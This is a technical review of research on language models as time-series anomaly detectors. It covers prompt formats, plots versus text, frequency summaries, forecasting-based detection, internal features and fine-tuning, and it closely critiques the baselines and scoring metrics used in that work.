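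A simpler remedy is to write the index next to each value, as in "0:244, 1:309, 2:2, 3:462". The model can then copy the index of the odd value instead of counting. One of Zhou and Yu's formats does this, with one index and one value per line. *Delving into Large Language Models for Effective Time-Series Anomaly Detection* identifies locating anomalies as one of two core difficulties for language models. Its method, LLM-TSAD, combines indices with de-seasonalization, which removes the regular cycle from the data. This combination improved F1 by up to 66.6% over earlier prompts.

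*Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Seo, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four models from 2024 and 2025 on Zhou and Yu's artificial series. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 rose from 0.13 with plain text to 0.63 with indices and de-seasonalization, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.18 to 0.54. A program that never reports an anomaly scores 0.32 on this test, because 32% of the series have no anomaly and it gets those right. All four models scored below 0.32 with plain text, and three scored above it with the new format. The indices and de-seasonalization were added together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the indices.

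Indices roughly double the length of a single-channel series. They add almost nothing to a series with many channels if each line holds one moment in time, because all the values on the line share an index. For the storage cluster, indices add about 4,000 tokens to 700,000.

### What the alternatives to raw digits hide

Downsampling, or keeping fewer readings, is the easiest way to shorten a series, but it can lose brief events. If 300 evenly spaced points replace 1,000, as in Zhou and Yu's test, a spike that lasts one step has about a 60% chance of leaving any trace, and that trace averages half the spike's original height. Downsampling can also make fast cycles look slow, so in this case a cycle that repeats every 4 steps would appear to repeat about every 20 steps.

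Summary statistics are shorter still. For the readings 20, 21, 19, 20, 22, 20, 45, the mean of 23.9 is well above the median of 20, which suggests that a reading is unusually high but doesn't show which one. Zhou and Yu avoided this loss by keeping the raw values and putting the mean, median and trend in front of them.

Stanzione and colleagues gave models a longer list of features called Catch22, which describes each channel with 22 standard measures of its shape and behaviour. This reduces the roughly 175,000 values in a recording to 3,762. But each feature covers the full 18 hours, so the list contains almost no information about timing, and a failure that lasts a minute barely changes it. They also tried plots, with one panel per channel, and descriptions that the same model had written from the plots. Averaged over five models, accuracy at locating the anomaly in time was 7% with the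 features, 7% with the plots and 2% with the descriptions. Accuracy at naming an affected channel was at most 2% with any of the three formats. The descriptions probably did worst on timing because the model could not recover details it had left out when writing them.

Plots make shape and position visible but limit precision. In an image 2,000 pixels wide with 13 panels side by side, each panel has about 150 columns of pixels for 1,021 readings. An outlier can also hide variation in the other readings by stretching the vertical axis. If a plot 500 pixels tall covers values from 0 to 4,500, each pixel spans 9 units, so readings between 19 and 22 form a flat line.

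De-seasonalization splits each value into a repeating part, a trend and a remainder, and subtracts the repeating part. In the earlier example of a change in rhythm, the values are 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1, 5, 5. If the program has learned the normal 1, 5 cycle, subtracting it leaves 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −4, 4, 0, 0, −4, 4, 0. The break is now obvious, but the model's input no longer contains the normal rhythm.

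Seo and colleagues supply the rhythm separately. Their program uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a series down into waves of different frequencies, and calculates the power P_k of each. It reports the strongest frequencies and the spectral entropy,

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ p_k log p_k

where K is the number of frequencies and p_k is the share of the total power at frequency k. H is near 0 when one rhythm dominates and near 1 when the power is spread evenly. One version of the summary covers the whole series, and another covers short overlapping windows. Seo and colleagues tested what each format reveals using artificial waves:

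| What the model received | Identified the main frequency | Identified several mixed frequencies | Detected a local change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values with indices | 24.5% | 24.7% | 11.5% |
| Values with indices and a plot | 23.5% | 18.1% | 80.5% |
| De-seasonalized values | 14.5% | 34.6% | 88.0% |
| Values with indices and a whole-series frequency summary | 95.5% | 91.9% | 8.5% |
| Values with indices and a windowed frequency summary | 52.0% | 43.0% | 90.5% |

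The whole-series summary shows a rhythm clearly but not when it changed. It also makes a single spike hard to find, because the spike's power is spread over all frequencies. The plot shows that a rhythm changed but not its exact frequency.

On the anomaly test, adding both summaries to the indexed, de-seasonalized text raised InternVL2's F1 from 0.29 to 0.47 but GPT-4o's only from 0.54 to 0.56. GPT-4o found more of the anomalies, but its precision fell from 0.66 to 0.59, apparently because the summaries also led it to raise more false alarms.

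### Limits of the format and limits of the model

If rounding or downsampling removes an anomaly, no model can find it. One way to check is to run a classical detector on the converted numbers. If the detector finds the anomaly, the conversion preserved enough evidence to detect it, so a language model that misses it failed for another reason.

In the frequency tests, adding a whole-series summary raised recovery of the main frequency from 24.5% to 95.5%. A program computes the summary from the same series, so it adds no information. The model already had the data it needed but did not do the calculation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models on nine calculation tasks and found that they relied heavily on long chains of written reasoning. A model that reasons at length, or runs code, might therefore need less help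 from the format than one that answers at once.

Models also perform differently with the same format. Given the same indexed, de-seasonalized text, InternVL2 had an F1 of 0.29 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.63. The best format can also depend on the model. In the storage-cluster tests, Mistral Medium did much worse than Mistral Large with the feature list, but with plots it was twice as likely as Mistral Large to identify when an anomaly occurred (14% against 7%).

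SigLLM's poor results from prompting models to list anomalies reflect limits in both the models and the method. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B were weak by current standards, and a newer model would probably choose better values from the same text. But it would still have only 200 or 500 readings, and the program would still flag every normal reading with the same value as an anomaly.

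## Asking a model to point out anomalies in a time series

The most direct way to use a language model as a detector is to show it a series and ask where the anomalies are. A program writes the series as text or draws it as a plot, then sends it to the model with an instruction. Zhou and Yu ask the model for the x-axis range of each anomaly, or an empty list if there are none. In a typical reply, the model lists steps 10 to 25 and steps 310 to 320. The program labels the steps in these ranges as anomalous and the rest as normal, then compares the labels with the true ones.

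The method needs no training, and nobody has to set a threshold. Zhong and colleagues treat it as a separate principle of detection, in which a judgement based on general knowledge replaces a calculated error. But Zhou and Yu's basic instruction doesn't specify what the series measures, what normal behaviour looks like or how large a deviation matters, so the model has to infer this from the values.

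Early results were poor. Alnegheimish and colleagues reported that SigLLM's forecasting method beat its direct prompts on all 11 data sets. It is hard to tell why a model fails on recorded data, which mixes several kinds of anomaly and often has doubtful labels. Zhou and Yu therefore generated their own series.

### Four models, 21 prompts and known anomalies

Each of their four main data sets has 400 series of 1,000 steps and one kind of anomaly:

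- Point: a regular wave between −1 and 1 dissolves into noise, for 27 steps on average.
- Range: random noise around zero jumps to values much further out, for 20 steps on average.
- Trend: a slow rise suddenly speeds up or reverses, for 89 steps on average.
- Frequency: the cycles of a regular wave become three times as fast, for 16 steps on average.

The generator draws the lengths of the normal and anomalous stretches at random, so some series contain no anomaly, and the correct answer for them is an empty list. They make up 10% of the frequency series, about 30% of the point and range series, and 57.5% of the trend series.

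Zhou and Yu tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2-76B, which all accept images and are now at least two years old. They gave each model 21 prompt variants, 13 with text and 8 with a plot. The variants changed the number format and the length of the series, added a solved example (one-shot prompting), or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The main measure was affiliation F1.

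The table shows the best score that any model reached with any prompt, the better score of two simple baselines that Zhou and Yu ran, and the scores of two programs that ignore the data. The last two scores follow from the share of series with an anomaly and the affiliation F1 of about 0.67 for flagging everything.

| Anomaly | Never report anything | Flag every step | Better simple baseline | Best model, text | Best model, plot |
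|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Range | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Trend | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Frequency | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

When given plots, the best model (Gemini each time) clearly detected point and range anomalies. On trend anomalies, it scored only slightly higher than a program that always answers "none", which scores 0.58. No model did well on frequency anomalies. These results are the best of many attempts, chosen by test score, so a user who had to pick one prompt in advance would probably do worse.

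The text results are much weaker than they look. On three of the four anomaly types, the best text score is no higher than a program would get by ignoring the data. The exception is range anomalies, the easiest type. Gemini's best text prompt had an affiliation F1 of 0.51 on these, but its ordinary F1 was only 0.08, lower than the 0.30 it would have scored by never reporting an anomaly.

### How much the simple baselines prove

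Zhou and Yu compared language models with two baselines, an isolation forest and a rule that flags the highest 2% and lowest 2% of the values in each series. They meant this as a sanity check, reasoning that if language models couldn't beat the simplest methods, findings about how the models work would be of little interest. They concluded that models given plots pass the check on point, range and trend anomalies.

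The check is easy to pass. On the frequency series, the isolation forest found every anomalous step, but its precision was 3.4%, exactly the share of steps that were anomalous. Flagging every step would give the same recall and precision. The isolation forest's results on the point series are almost as uninformative. The 2% rule always flags something, so it scores zero on any series without an anomaly, which caps its score on the trend data at 0.425.

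Neither baseline uses the order of the readings, though that order is what makes three of the four types anomalous. The matrix profile would be a fairer baseline, because it should detect that a burst of noise resembles no other part of a regular wave. Zhou and Yu's comparison therefore shows that a model given a plot beats methods unsuited to the task, but not that it beats a competent classical detector.

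They also tested the models on Yahoo's series, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 with plots and neither baseline exceeded 0.22. This gap is also misleading, because the baselines' recall suggests that only about a third of these series contained an anomaly. If so, a program that always answered "none" would score about 0.67.

### Why plots beat text

A vision-language model cuts an image into small square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these together with the words of the prompt. A plot contains no more information than the same series written as text, but it shows the shape of the series at once. In text, a model has to compare values dozens of tokens apart to notice that a wave has become irregular. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (He, Alnegheimish and Reimherr) similarly argues that detectors trained on numbers lack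 the visual reasoning that human experts use to identify contextual anomalies.

Zhou and Yu's evidence that models detect anomalies better from plots than from text is fairly strong. They gave the same models the same series in both forms. They also tried more text prompts than plot prompts and compared the best of each, which should have favoured text. To check that attaching an image doesn't switch the user to a better model, they gave GPT-4o-mini a general test of knowledge and reasoning with and without a small blank picture attached to each question, and it scored 61.5% both times.

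They report one exception, that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini found frequency anomalies better in text than in plots, but it probably isn't a real one. When GPT-4o-mini saw plots of the frequency series with no solved example, its affiliation F1 was exactly 0.10, the score for answering "none" every time. With text it scored 0.49, but its ordinary F1 was 0.09, so most of the intervals it named were wrong. The text prompts made the model guess, which raises affiliation F1 because the measure gives partial credit for a wrong alarm and none for failing to flag an anomaly.

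### Where plots fail

A model that reads a plot can only roughly estimate positions from the axis labels. On point anomalies, Gemini with the first plot prompt scored an affiliation F1 of 0.94 but an ordinary F1 of 0.61. Its recall was 0.91 and its precision 0.52, which suggests that it located the anomalies but marked intervals that were too wide. On range anomalies, precision fell to 0.33. An engineer looking for a fault may not mind an interval twice as long as it should be, but a program that deletes or repairs the flagged readings would damage a lot of good data.

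Image resolution is a harder limit. The waves in the frequency data repeat about every 33 steps, so a plot of 1,000 steps shows about 30 cycles. The average anomaly lasts 16 steps, about half a normal cycle. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, it takes up 16 pixels, about the width of one image patch in many models. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini mostly reported no anomalies.

Longer recordings make this worse. The univariate series in TSB-AD average about 52,000 steps, so a plot 1,000 pixels wide would put about 52 readings in each column of pixels. A program can cut the series into windows and plot each one, but then the model can't compare a window with last week's unless the program supplies both. Plotting many channels together also leaves less space for each, which may be one reason plots did so badly in the storage-cluster tests.

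A solved example might show the model what to look for. *See it, Think it, Sorted* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents a plot-based detector built around this idea. Zhou and Yu's results suggest that the benefit depends on the model. One example raised GPT-4o-mini's scores on plots from 0.60 to 0.72 for point anomalies and from 0.10 to 0.29 for frequency anomalies. It lowered InternVL2's scores from 0.61 to 0.49 for point anomalies and from 0.76 to 0.59 for range anomalies.

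When Zhou and Yu added noise to the normal parts of the point series, Gemini's score with a plain plot prompt fell from 0.94 to 0.41. With one solved example in the prompt, it was 0.87. Real sensors are noisy, so the score on clean data is a poor guide to how well the plain prompt would work on their readings.

### Do models miss what people miss?

People find it hard to see a gradual change of speed. To test whether models share this weakness, Zhou and Yu made "flat trend" series in which the rise speeds up only slightly. Five volunteers found none of 20 such anomalies, compared with an average of 17.2 out of 20 obvious ones. The models scored about the same on the flat series as on the ordinary trend series, so Zhou and Yu concluded that the models don't share this weakness.

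The scores fit the opposite conclusion at least as well. In both data sets, 57.5% of the series have no anomaly, so a model that never reports one scores 0.575. On the flat series, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini scored exactly 0.575 with a plain plot prompt, and the highest score for any model with any prompt was 0.58. The models missed the subtle anomalies just as the volunteers did. Their scores barely changed between the two data sets because they had also found few of the obvious trend anomalies.

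### Reasoning, arithmetic and length

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Zhou and Yu tried two forms. In one, they added the sentence "Let's think step by step." In the other, they gave the model a solved example with a description of the normal pattern, the anomalous interval and an explanation of what was wrong with it. They report that scores dropped steadily across all models and anomaly types, and found no evidence that reasoning helps.

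Most of the drops are real, and some are large. Asking for reasoning cut Gemini's score on point anomalies in text from 0.41 to 0.19, and InternVL2's on plots of range anomalies from 0.76 to 0.34. But the full results also include gains. With a reasoned example in text, GPT-4o-mini improved on three of the four anomaly types, including from 0.40 to 0.47 on point anomalies. Gemini's score with the plain plot prompt had fallen to 0.41 on the noisy point series, and adding "Let's think step by step" doubled it to 0.82.

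So the experiment supports only the narrower claim that asking these four models to reason usually made their answers worse. It doesn't show why. A long answer gives a model more chances to make a reasoning error that leads to a false alarm, and it may also make the list of intervals harder for the program to extract. The experiment also doesn't show that a model trained to reason would do badly.

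The arithmetic experiment tested a conjecture from work on forecasting that models continue a straight line by repeated addition. Zhou and Yu put a fake lesson in the prompt, in which a mathematician had "proven" that carrying digits is wrong. Gemini's accuracy on five-digit addition fell from 100% to 12%, but it still answered every question in a small logic test correctly. Control prompts contained the same lesson with correct addition. Anomaly detection scores were mostly similar with either lesson.

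This is a clever design, but it can only detect harm on tasks the model could do in the first place. The conjecture concerns trends in text, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.05 after the correct lesson and 0.06 after the false one, both far below the score for reporting nothing. The lesson itself did more harm than the error in it. On point anomalies in text, Gemini fell from 0.41 with no lesson to 0.19 with correct addition and 0.18 with false addition. Plots give a better test, and Gemini's results there (0.67 and 0.64 on trends) suggest that it wasn't adding up columns of digits. However, comparing two numbers requires no carrying, so the models may still rely on simpler arithmetic.

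Another conjecture was that models recognise repeating patterns in text because they tend to repeat tokens they have already seen. Slight noise breaks the exact repetition but leaves the overall pattern intact. If the conjecture were right, noise should lower scores much more for text prompts than for plots, and it didn't. But again, detection was already poor without the noise, so there was little for it to disrupt. Gemini's text score on frequency anomalies fell from 0.54 to 0.45, and both figures are below the score for flagging everything.

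Shortening the text from 1,000 values to 300 helped in most cases. Gemini's gain appears real, since its ordinary F1 on range anomalies also rose, from 0.03 to 0.08. GPT-4o-mini's gain on frequency anomalies is more doubtful, because its affiliation F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.49 while its ordinary F1 fell from 0.11 to 0.09. The most likely explanation is that the model often answered "none" to the long text and started guessing when the text was shorter.

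The four models also differed so much that an average over them means little. Qwen-VL-Chat scored exactly zero with plain text on all four types, though returning an empty list every time would have scored 0.58 on the trend series. It scored above zero in text only when the prompt included summary statistics, put spaces between the digits or asked for reasoning. The same statistics (mean, median and trend) lowered Gemini's score on range anomalies from 0.50 to 0.28, even though they should make out-of-range values obvious.

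### Giving the model positions and rhythms

If a model can detect an anomaly but can't locate it, the simplest remedy is to supply the position of each value. LLM-TSAD, the method from *Delving into Large Language Models for Effective Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, does this with indices. It also removes the regular cycle from the series, because its developers found that models have difficulty understanding complex patterns over time.

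Seo and colleagues later measured how much each part contributed, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a newer, larger relative of Qwen-VL-Chat. They then added their own frequency summaries, one at a time. The model also received a plot in every case. The scores are ordinary F1 on Zhou and Yu's series.

| Input, together with a plot | Frequency | Point | Range | Trend | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values with indices | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
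| The same, with the regular cycle removed | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Plus a windowed frequency summary | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Plus a whole-series frequency summary | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With a plot and no indexed values, the same model averaged 0.47, so most of the improvement came from adding indexed text to the plot. This supports the diagnosis about location, since the plot probably shows the model that something is wrong and the text lets it copy the exact time steps. Removing the cycle improved detection of frequency and trend anomalies but reduced F1 on point anomalies from 0.88 to 0.78. A burst of noise in a regular wave is easy to see before the wave is removed, and subtracting the wave imperfectly leaves new disturbances.

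Other models also did better with text and a plot together than with either alone. Under LLM-TSAD, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.54 with text alone, 0.42 with a plot alone and 0.70 with both. The rise from 0.42 to 0.70 matches the 66.6% that the LLM-TSAD paper reports as its largest gain over 21 earlier prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.63 with text alone, 0.57 with a plot alone and 0.77 with both.

Indices helped less clearly in Zhou and Yu's own tests. A text format with an index beside each value lowered Gemini-1.5-Flash's affiliation F1 on point, range and frequency anomalies. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. For GPT-4o-mini on range anomalies, the indexed format lowered affiliation F1 from 0.43 to 0.39 but raised ordinary F1 from 0.08 to 0.19. Zhou and Yu also used weaker models, and their text prompts didn't include a plot to show where to look.

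Zhou and Yu suggested running a Fourier analysis before giving plots to a model, and Seo and colleagues tested a version of that advice with their summaries. The summaries helped Qwen2.5 and InternVL2, but with a plot present GPT-4o's F1 stayed at 0.70 and Gemini's rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. When Gemini received the windowed summary without the whole-series one, its F1 dropped to 0.63. A list of local rhythms seems to mislead the model unless it also receives the typical one. In these tests the program calculated both summaries after subtracting the regular cycle, so they describe the remaining rhythm rather than the machine's normal one. That may be one reason frequency anomalies remained the hardest type, at 0.41.

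### Results on recorded data

Artificial series are an easy test for LLM-TSAD because their cycles are perfectly regular and simple to subtract. Its developers therefore also compared language models with 16 other detectors on eight data sets from TSB-AD. They report that language models have their own advantages in some situations, where reasoning about context helps. Seo and colleagues used the same eight data sets and give scores for the strongest detector of each of three kinds.

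| Detector | F1 | Affiliation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Zhou and Yu's prompting | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| USAD, an autoencoder | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Chronos, a pretrained forecaster | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Spectral residual, a frequency-based method | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLM-TSAD | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLM-TSAD with frequency summaries | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked last or first depending on the input. Testing only the plain prompt would have made it look useless as a detector, and many early assessments of language models rest on similar prompts.

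Ranking first here is weaker evidence than ranking first on the full benchmark would be. The comparison covers only eight of the 23 data sets, so the full ranking could easily differ. The three competing methods also don't include k-means or a nearest-neighbour detector, which have been among the strongest on TSB-AD. The classical results depend on the choice of thresholds, and the best F1 in the comparison is only 0.40. The spectral residual method also works on frequencies, and LLM-TSAD performs its decomposition before passing data to the model, so ordinary signal processing accounts for some of the language model's lead.

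### Does step-by-step reasoning still hurt?

Other papers from 2024 reached different conclusions from Zhou and Yu. Dong, Huang and Cao (2024), in *Can LLMs Serve As Time Series Anomaly Detectors?*, also found that models can't do the task when simply asked to, but GPT-4 became competitive with their baselines once the prompt contained solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Large Language Models can Deliver Accurate and Interpretable Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2024) likewise reports that reasoning steps written specifically for anomalies improve detection. These results don't necessarily conflict with Zhou and Yu's, because these prompts specify what to check, unlike "Let's think step by step".

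Later tests of Zhou and Yu's prompts mostly agree with the original results. In Seo and colleagues' tests, adding a solved example and a request for step-by-step reasoning to a plain plot prompt lowered F1 from 0.57 to 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.42 to 0.33 for GPT-4o and from 0.47 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5, but raised it from 0.24 to 0.34 for InternVL2. The drops may not be due to the request to reason, because Zhou and Yu had already found that an example alone can lower a score.

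Testing a prompt that asks for reasoning reveals little about models trained to reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, can reason before it answers regardless of the prompt. A more informative experiment would give a current model the same series with its reasoning switched on and off, and score the answers with a measure that doesn't reward guessing. Reasoning may make a model more cautious, and that alone could lower its affiliation F1.

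The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. *AnomSeer* (2026) finds that models reading plots often rely on coarse visual impressions and so miss frequency shifts and small drifts. Its method trains the model on worked reasoning that contains real calculations, including a Fourier transform and a matrix profile. Zumarraga and colleagues' tests, which included GPT-5.5, suggest that a model can also do such calculations by running code. Letting a model examine a long series that way roughly doubled the overlap between its intervals and the true ones. The models Zhou and Yu tested couldn't run code, so they had to do any calculation in the text of their answers. Zhou and Yu's finding holds for those 2024 models and shouldn't be used to predict how a 2026 model with code would perform.

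## Forecast errors, internal features and fine-tuning

A program can use a language model to detect anomalies without asking it about them, either by having it forecast the series and measuring the error or by looking for unusual patterns in the network's internal activations. Developers can also fine-tune the model on thousands of examples and then ask it about anomalies directly. Models trained only on time series are an alternative to all three approaches, so it matters whether training on text helps.

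### Forecasting with SigLLM

SigLLM's forecasting method uses a language model for the task its developers trained it on, which is predicting the next token. Alnegheimish and colleagues wrote the series as digits and then proceeded as follows:

1. Show the model 140 consecutive values and have it write the next five. Do this ten times, because the model picks its tokens partly at random and each continuation differs.
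2. Move the window forward by one value and repeat. Most values then have five forecasts from different starting points in each of the ten runs. Take the median of the five.
3. Reduce the ten remaining forecasts to one, using their mean, median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile.
4. Calculate the absolute or squared gap between forecast and reality. Optionally, smooth the gaps with a moving average that gives recent ones more weight.
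5. Flag any gap more than four standard deviations from the mean gap, measured over a sliding stretch one third as long as the series.

They published the results in 2024, using models from 2023. The 11 data sets contain 492 series and 2,349 anomalies.

| Method | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| AER, a neural network that forecasts and reconstructs | 0.753 |
| ARIMA, a classical forecasting formula | 0.582 |
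| SigLLM forecasting, Mistral-7B | 0.525 |
| Moving average | 0.458 |
| SigLLM direct prompting, Mistral-7B | 0.223 |
| SigLLM direct prompting, GPT-3.5 | 0.133 |

Cost limited the forecasting test of GPT-3.5 to about 5% of the series, where it did about as well as Mistral.

The 0.525 overstates SigLLM's performance. Steps 3 and 4 allow 16 combinations, and the figure is based on the best one for each data set, which can only be chosen using the test labels. The best single combination averages only 0.410, less than the moving average. It nearly fails on two Yahoo data sets whose anomalies are mostly single points (F1 of 0.008 and 0.016), because smoothing flattens an error that lasts one step. Without smoothing, SigLLM reaches 0.376 and 0.363 on them but does worse on several other data sets. The finding that forecasting beat direct prompting on all 11 data sets also depends on choosing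 a combination for each data set. With the best single combination, forecasting scores lower than Mistral's direct answers on three of them.

### Why forecasting worked better than asking

Even 0.410 is well above 0.223, and direct prompting also used the labels. Alnegheimish and colleagues sampled ten answers per window and kept a value only if enough answers and enough overlapping windows agreed on it. They chose both cut-offs by F1 on the test data. For some windows the models kept flagging more than half of the values, and the program discarded those answers. After this filtering, Mistral's precision was still only 0.219, compared with 0.613 for forecasting.

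Much of the gap is probably explained by how little a forecasting model has to do. An ordinary program compares its forecasts with the actual values, tracks each value's position and sets the threshold from a third of the series. A model that answers directly has to decide what is normal from 200 or 500 values and report the anomalies in a form that the program can trace back to the right positions.

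A forecast also doesn't have to be accurate to reveal anomalies. In one Yahoo series, Mistral missed the upward trend, but SigLLM still found every anomaly because the forecast errors at the anomalies stood out from the errors elsewhere. Alnegheimish and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

Forecasting with GPT-3.5 cost $4.30 per series, against $1.69 for direct prompting, so running it on all 492 series would have cost about $2,100. The language models took between half an hour and two hours per series. Forecasting was slow and expensive because the window moves one value at a time, so an average Yahoo series of 1,561 values needs about 1,400 windows, each with ten continuations. A live system would process only the newest window, which took about five seconds. That is fast enough for one sensor that reports every minute, but the storage cluster's 171 channels would need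 14 minutes of computing for each minute of data on the same hardware.

### Smaller forecasters

Forecasting models can also be pretrained on time series instead of text. Nguyen (2025), in *Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection Using Time Series Foundational Models*, tested two such models, UniTS and TimesFM, on the same 492 series. UniTS had a mean F1 score of 0.478 and averaged 21 seconds per series, while TimesFM scored 0.472 and averaged 13 seconds. Nguyen was surprised that SigLLM scored higher, at 0.525, and suggested that the language model's much greater size might explain it.

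The choice of settings is a more likely explanation. Nguyen's method smoothed the errors, so UniTS and TimesFM scored below 0.08 on the two Yahoo data sets with single-point anomalies, as SigLLM does when it smooths them. On the other nine data sets, both average 0.57, compared with 0.56 for SigLLM with the best settings for each data set. Both also beat the 0.410 SigLLM gets with one fixed combination of settings.

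*On Cost-Effectiveness of Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), from the Politecnico di Torino, reaches a similar conclusion about size. Its main model is a version of Chronos, which sorts values into bins and gives each bin a token so that a standard language-model network can learn to forecast. This version was trained on real and artificial time series and has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about a tenth as many as Mistral-7B. Its F1 on Yahoo's data was 0.679 without fine-tuning, and 0.730 when fine-tuned on half of the series and tested on the other half. SigLLM's forecasting method scored 0.534 on Yahoo's data, and GPT-4o-mini, given plots, scored 0.513.

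The small models also needed less hardware to train. Dong and colleagues needed two high-end GPUs and about 130 GB of memory to fine-tune Llama-3-8B, even with a memory-saving method, whereas the Turin group trained every parameter of its models on a single workstation. But the classical detectors still score higher. In Alnegheimish and colleagues' results, ARIMA averages 0.77 on the four Yahoo data sets and the matrix profile 0.76, both above the fine-tuned Chronos.

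### Reading the model's internal features

All forecasting detectors can miss anomalies that are easy to predict, such as a frozen sensor repeating the same value. In *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) argue that this problem gets worse as models improve, because a sufficiently capable model will forecast or reconstruct the anomalies too. They therefore used the model's internal features instead of its predictions.

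Inside a language model, each token is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which every layer of the network revises. Hermary and colleagues put the measurements in at this level and never wrote them as digits:

1. Take the readings of all channels at one time step and stretch them, by interpolation, into a list as long as a token's.
2. Pass a window of up to 128 such steps through the model and join the lists that come out.
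3. Compress the result with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the windows differ most.
4. Fit an isolation forest to all the windows and use its scores.

The isolation assumption in the title is that anomalous windows are rare and have features far from those of normal windows, so a few random cuts separate them. This assumption fails if a fault lasts for much of the recording, because its windows then form their own cluster and are no easier to isolate than normal ones.

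The table gives AUROC, the percentage chance that a random anomalous window gets a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Detector | Servers | Pump | Water treatment | Water distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyTransformer, trained on each data set | 79 | 80 | 81 | 53 |
| Features of Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 66 | 72 | 64 | 44 |
| Reconstruction error of MOMENT, pretrained on time series | 65 | 44 | 25 | 49 |
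| Forecast error of Chronos-2, pretrained on time series | 61 | 37 | 28 | 56 |

Chronos-2's score of 28 on the water treatment plant data means it usually predicted anomalous windows better than normal ones. Qwen2's features avoid this problem, but they are clearly worse than a detector trained for the task, and worse than guessing on the water distribution data.

The language models' internal features do improve on simpler ones. Hermary and colleagues also fitted an isolation forest to the raw readings and to the stretched lists before they entered the model. On average, features from all four language models they tested (GPT-2, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B) beat the raw readings, and those from Mistral and Qwen2 scored up to about 20 points higher than the stretched lists. The comparison with Chronos-2 and MOMENT is less fair, as they acknowledge, because the isolation forest uses the whole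 test recording to decide what is unusual.

The version of Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters scored 7 to 8 points below the one with half a billion. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot try it on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Fine-tuning a model to answer

Fine-tuning keeps the direct question and changes the model. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatAD*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to say whether a series is normal or anomalous and to explain why. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights W fixed and learns a small correction:

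W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but at the rank of 16 used for ChatAD, B and A together contain only about 131,000. Training still took 36 to 62 hours on data-centre GPUs.

Sun and colleagues' training data consisted of about 80% of ANDE, a collection of 37,000 questions about anomalies, and 10,011 dialogues that they generated with GPT-5 models for about $2,000. In each dialogue, one copy of the model plays a consultant who asks about features such as trend, seasonality or local peaks, and another plays a client who answers. A third plays an intern who reads the exchange and guesses whether the series is anomalous, and a fourth plays a supervisor who checks the guess against the true label. The program keeps an exchange only if the guess is right.

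On the remaining ANDE questions, the results look excellent:

| Model | F1 | False alarms on normal series |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 52.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama3-8B, untuned | 59.8% | 69.0% |
| TimeMQA-Llama3-8B, tuned earlier on several time series tasks | 67.2% | 18.6% |
| ChatAD-Llama3-8B | 74.8% | not compared here |
| ChatAD-Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% | 4.6% |

All nine baselines are language models, so the experiment can't show whether ChatAD beats a classical detector or even a simple rule. Adding the reasoning dialogues to the ordinary ANDE questions raised F1 by only 1 to 3 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on labelled questions like those in the test.

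That practice did not carry over to new data. Sun and colleagues built a smart-grid data set that none of the models could have seen in training. The three ChatAD models scored between 67.18% and 67.20% on it, and untuned Llama3-8B scored 67.11%. If 50.6% of the series are anomalous, a program that calls every series anomalous scores 67.2%. Several quite different models scored within a tenth of a point of that figure, most likely because they all answered "anomalous" almost every time.

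A second round of training, called TKTO, used ratings of answers instead of correct labels. Each answer gets a score S, half from a language model and half from people, which a formula turns into a weight:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (S − 60)))

An answer with a score of 80 has a weight of 0.88 and one with a score of 40 has a weight of 0.12, so training mostly pushes the model towards the first and away from the second. The training improved forecasting and general reasoning about time series, but F1 stayed at 92.0% on ANDE and rose only to 68.1% on the smart-grid data.

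Sun and colleagues present one traffic series as an example of near-human analysis: 185, 79, 97, 82, 87, 81, 87, 78, 78, 80, 80, 93, 74, 84, 80, 83. ChatAD called it "Normal with a mild anomaly" and pointed to the 97 and the 74, but didn't mention the 185. On the median-based score of Iglewicz and Hoaglin, the 185 scores 23, above their cut-off of 3.5. No other value exceeds the cut-off.

The worked calculations in AnomSeer's training data give a model something more definite to imitate than a plausible description.
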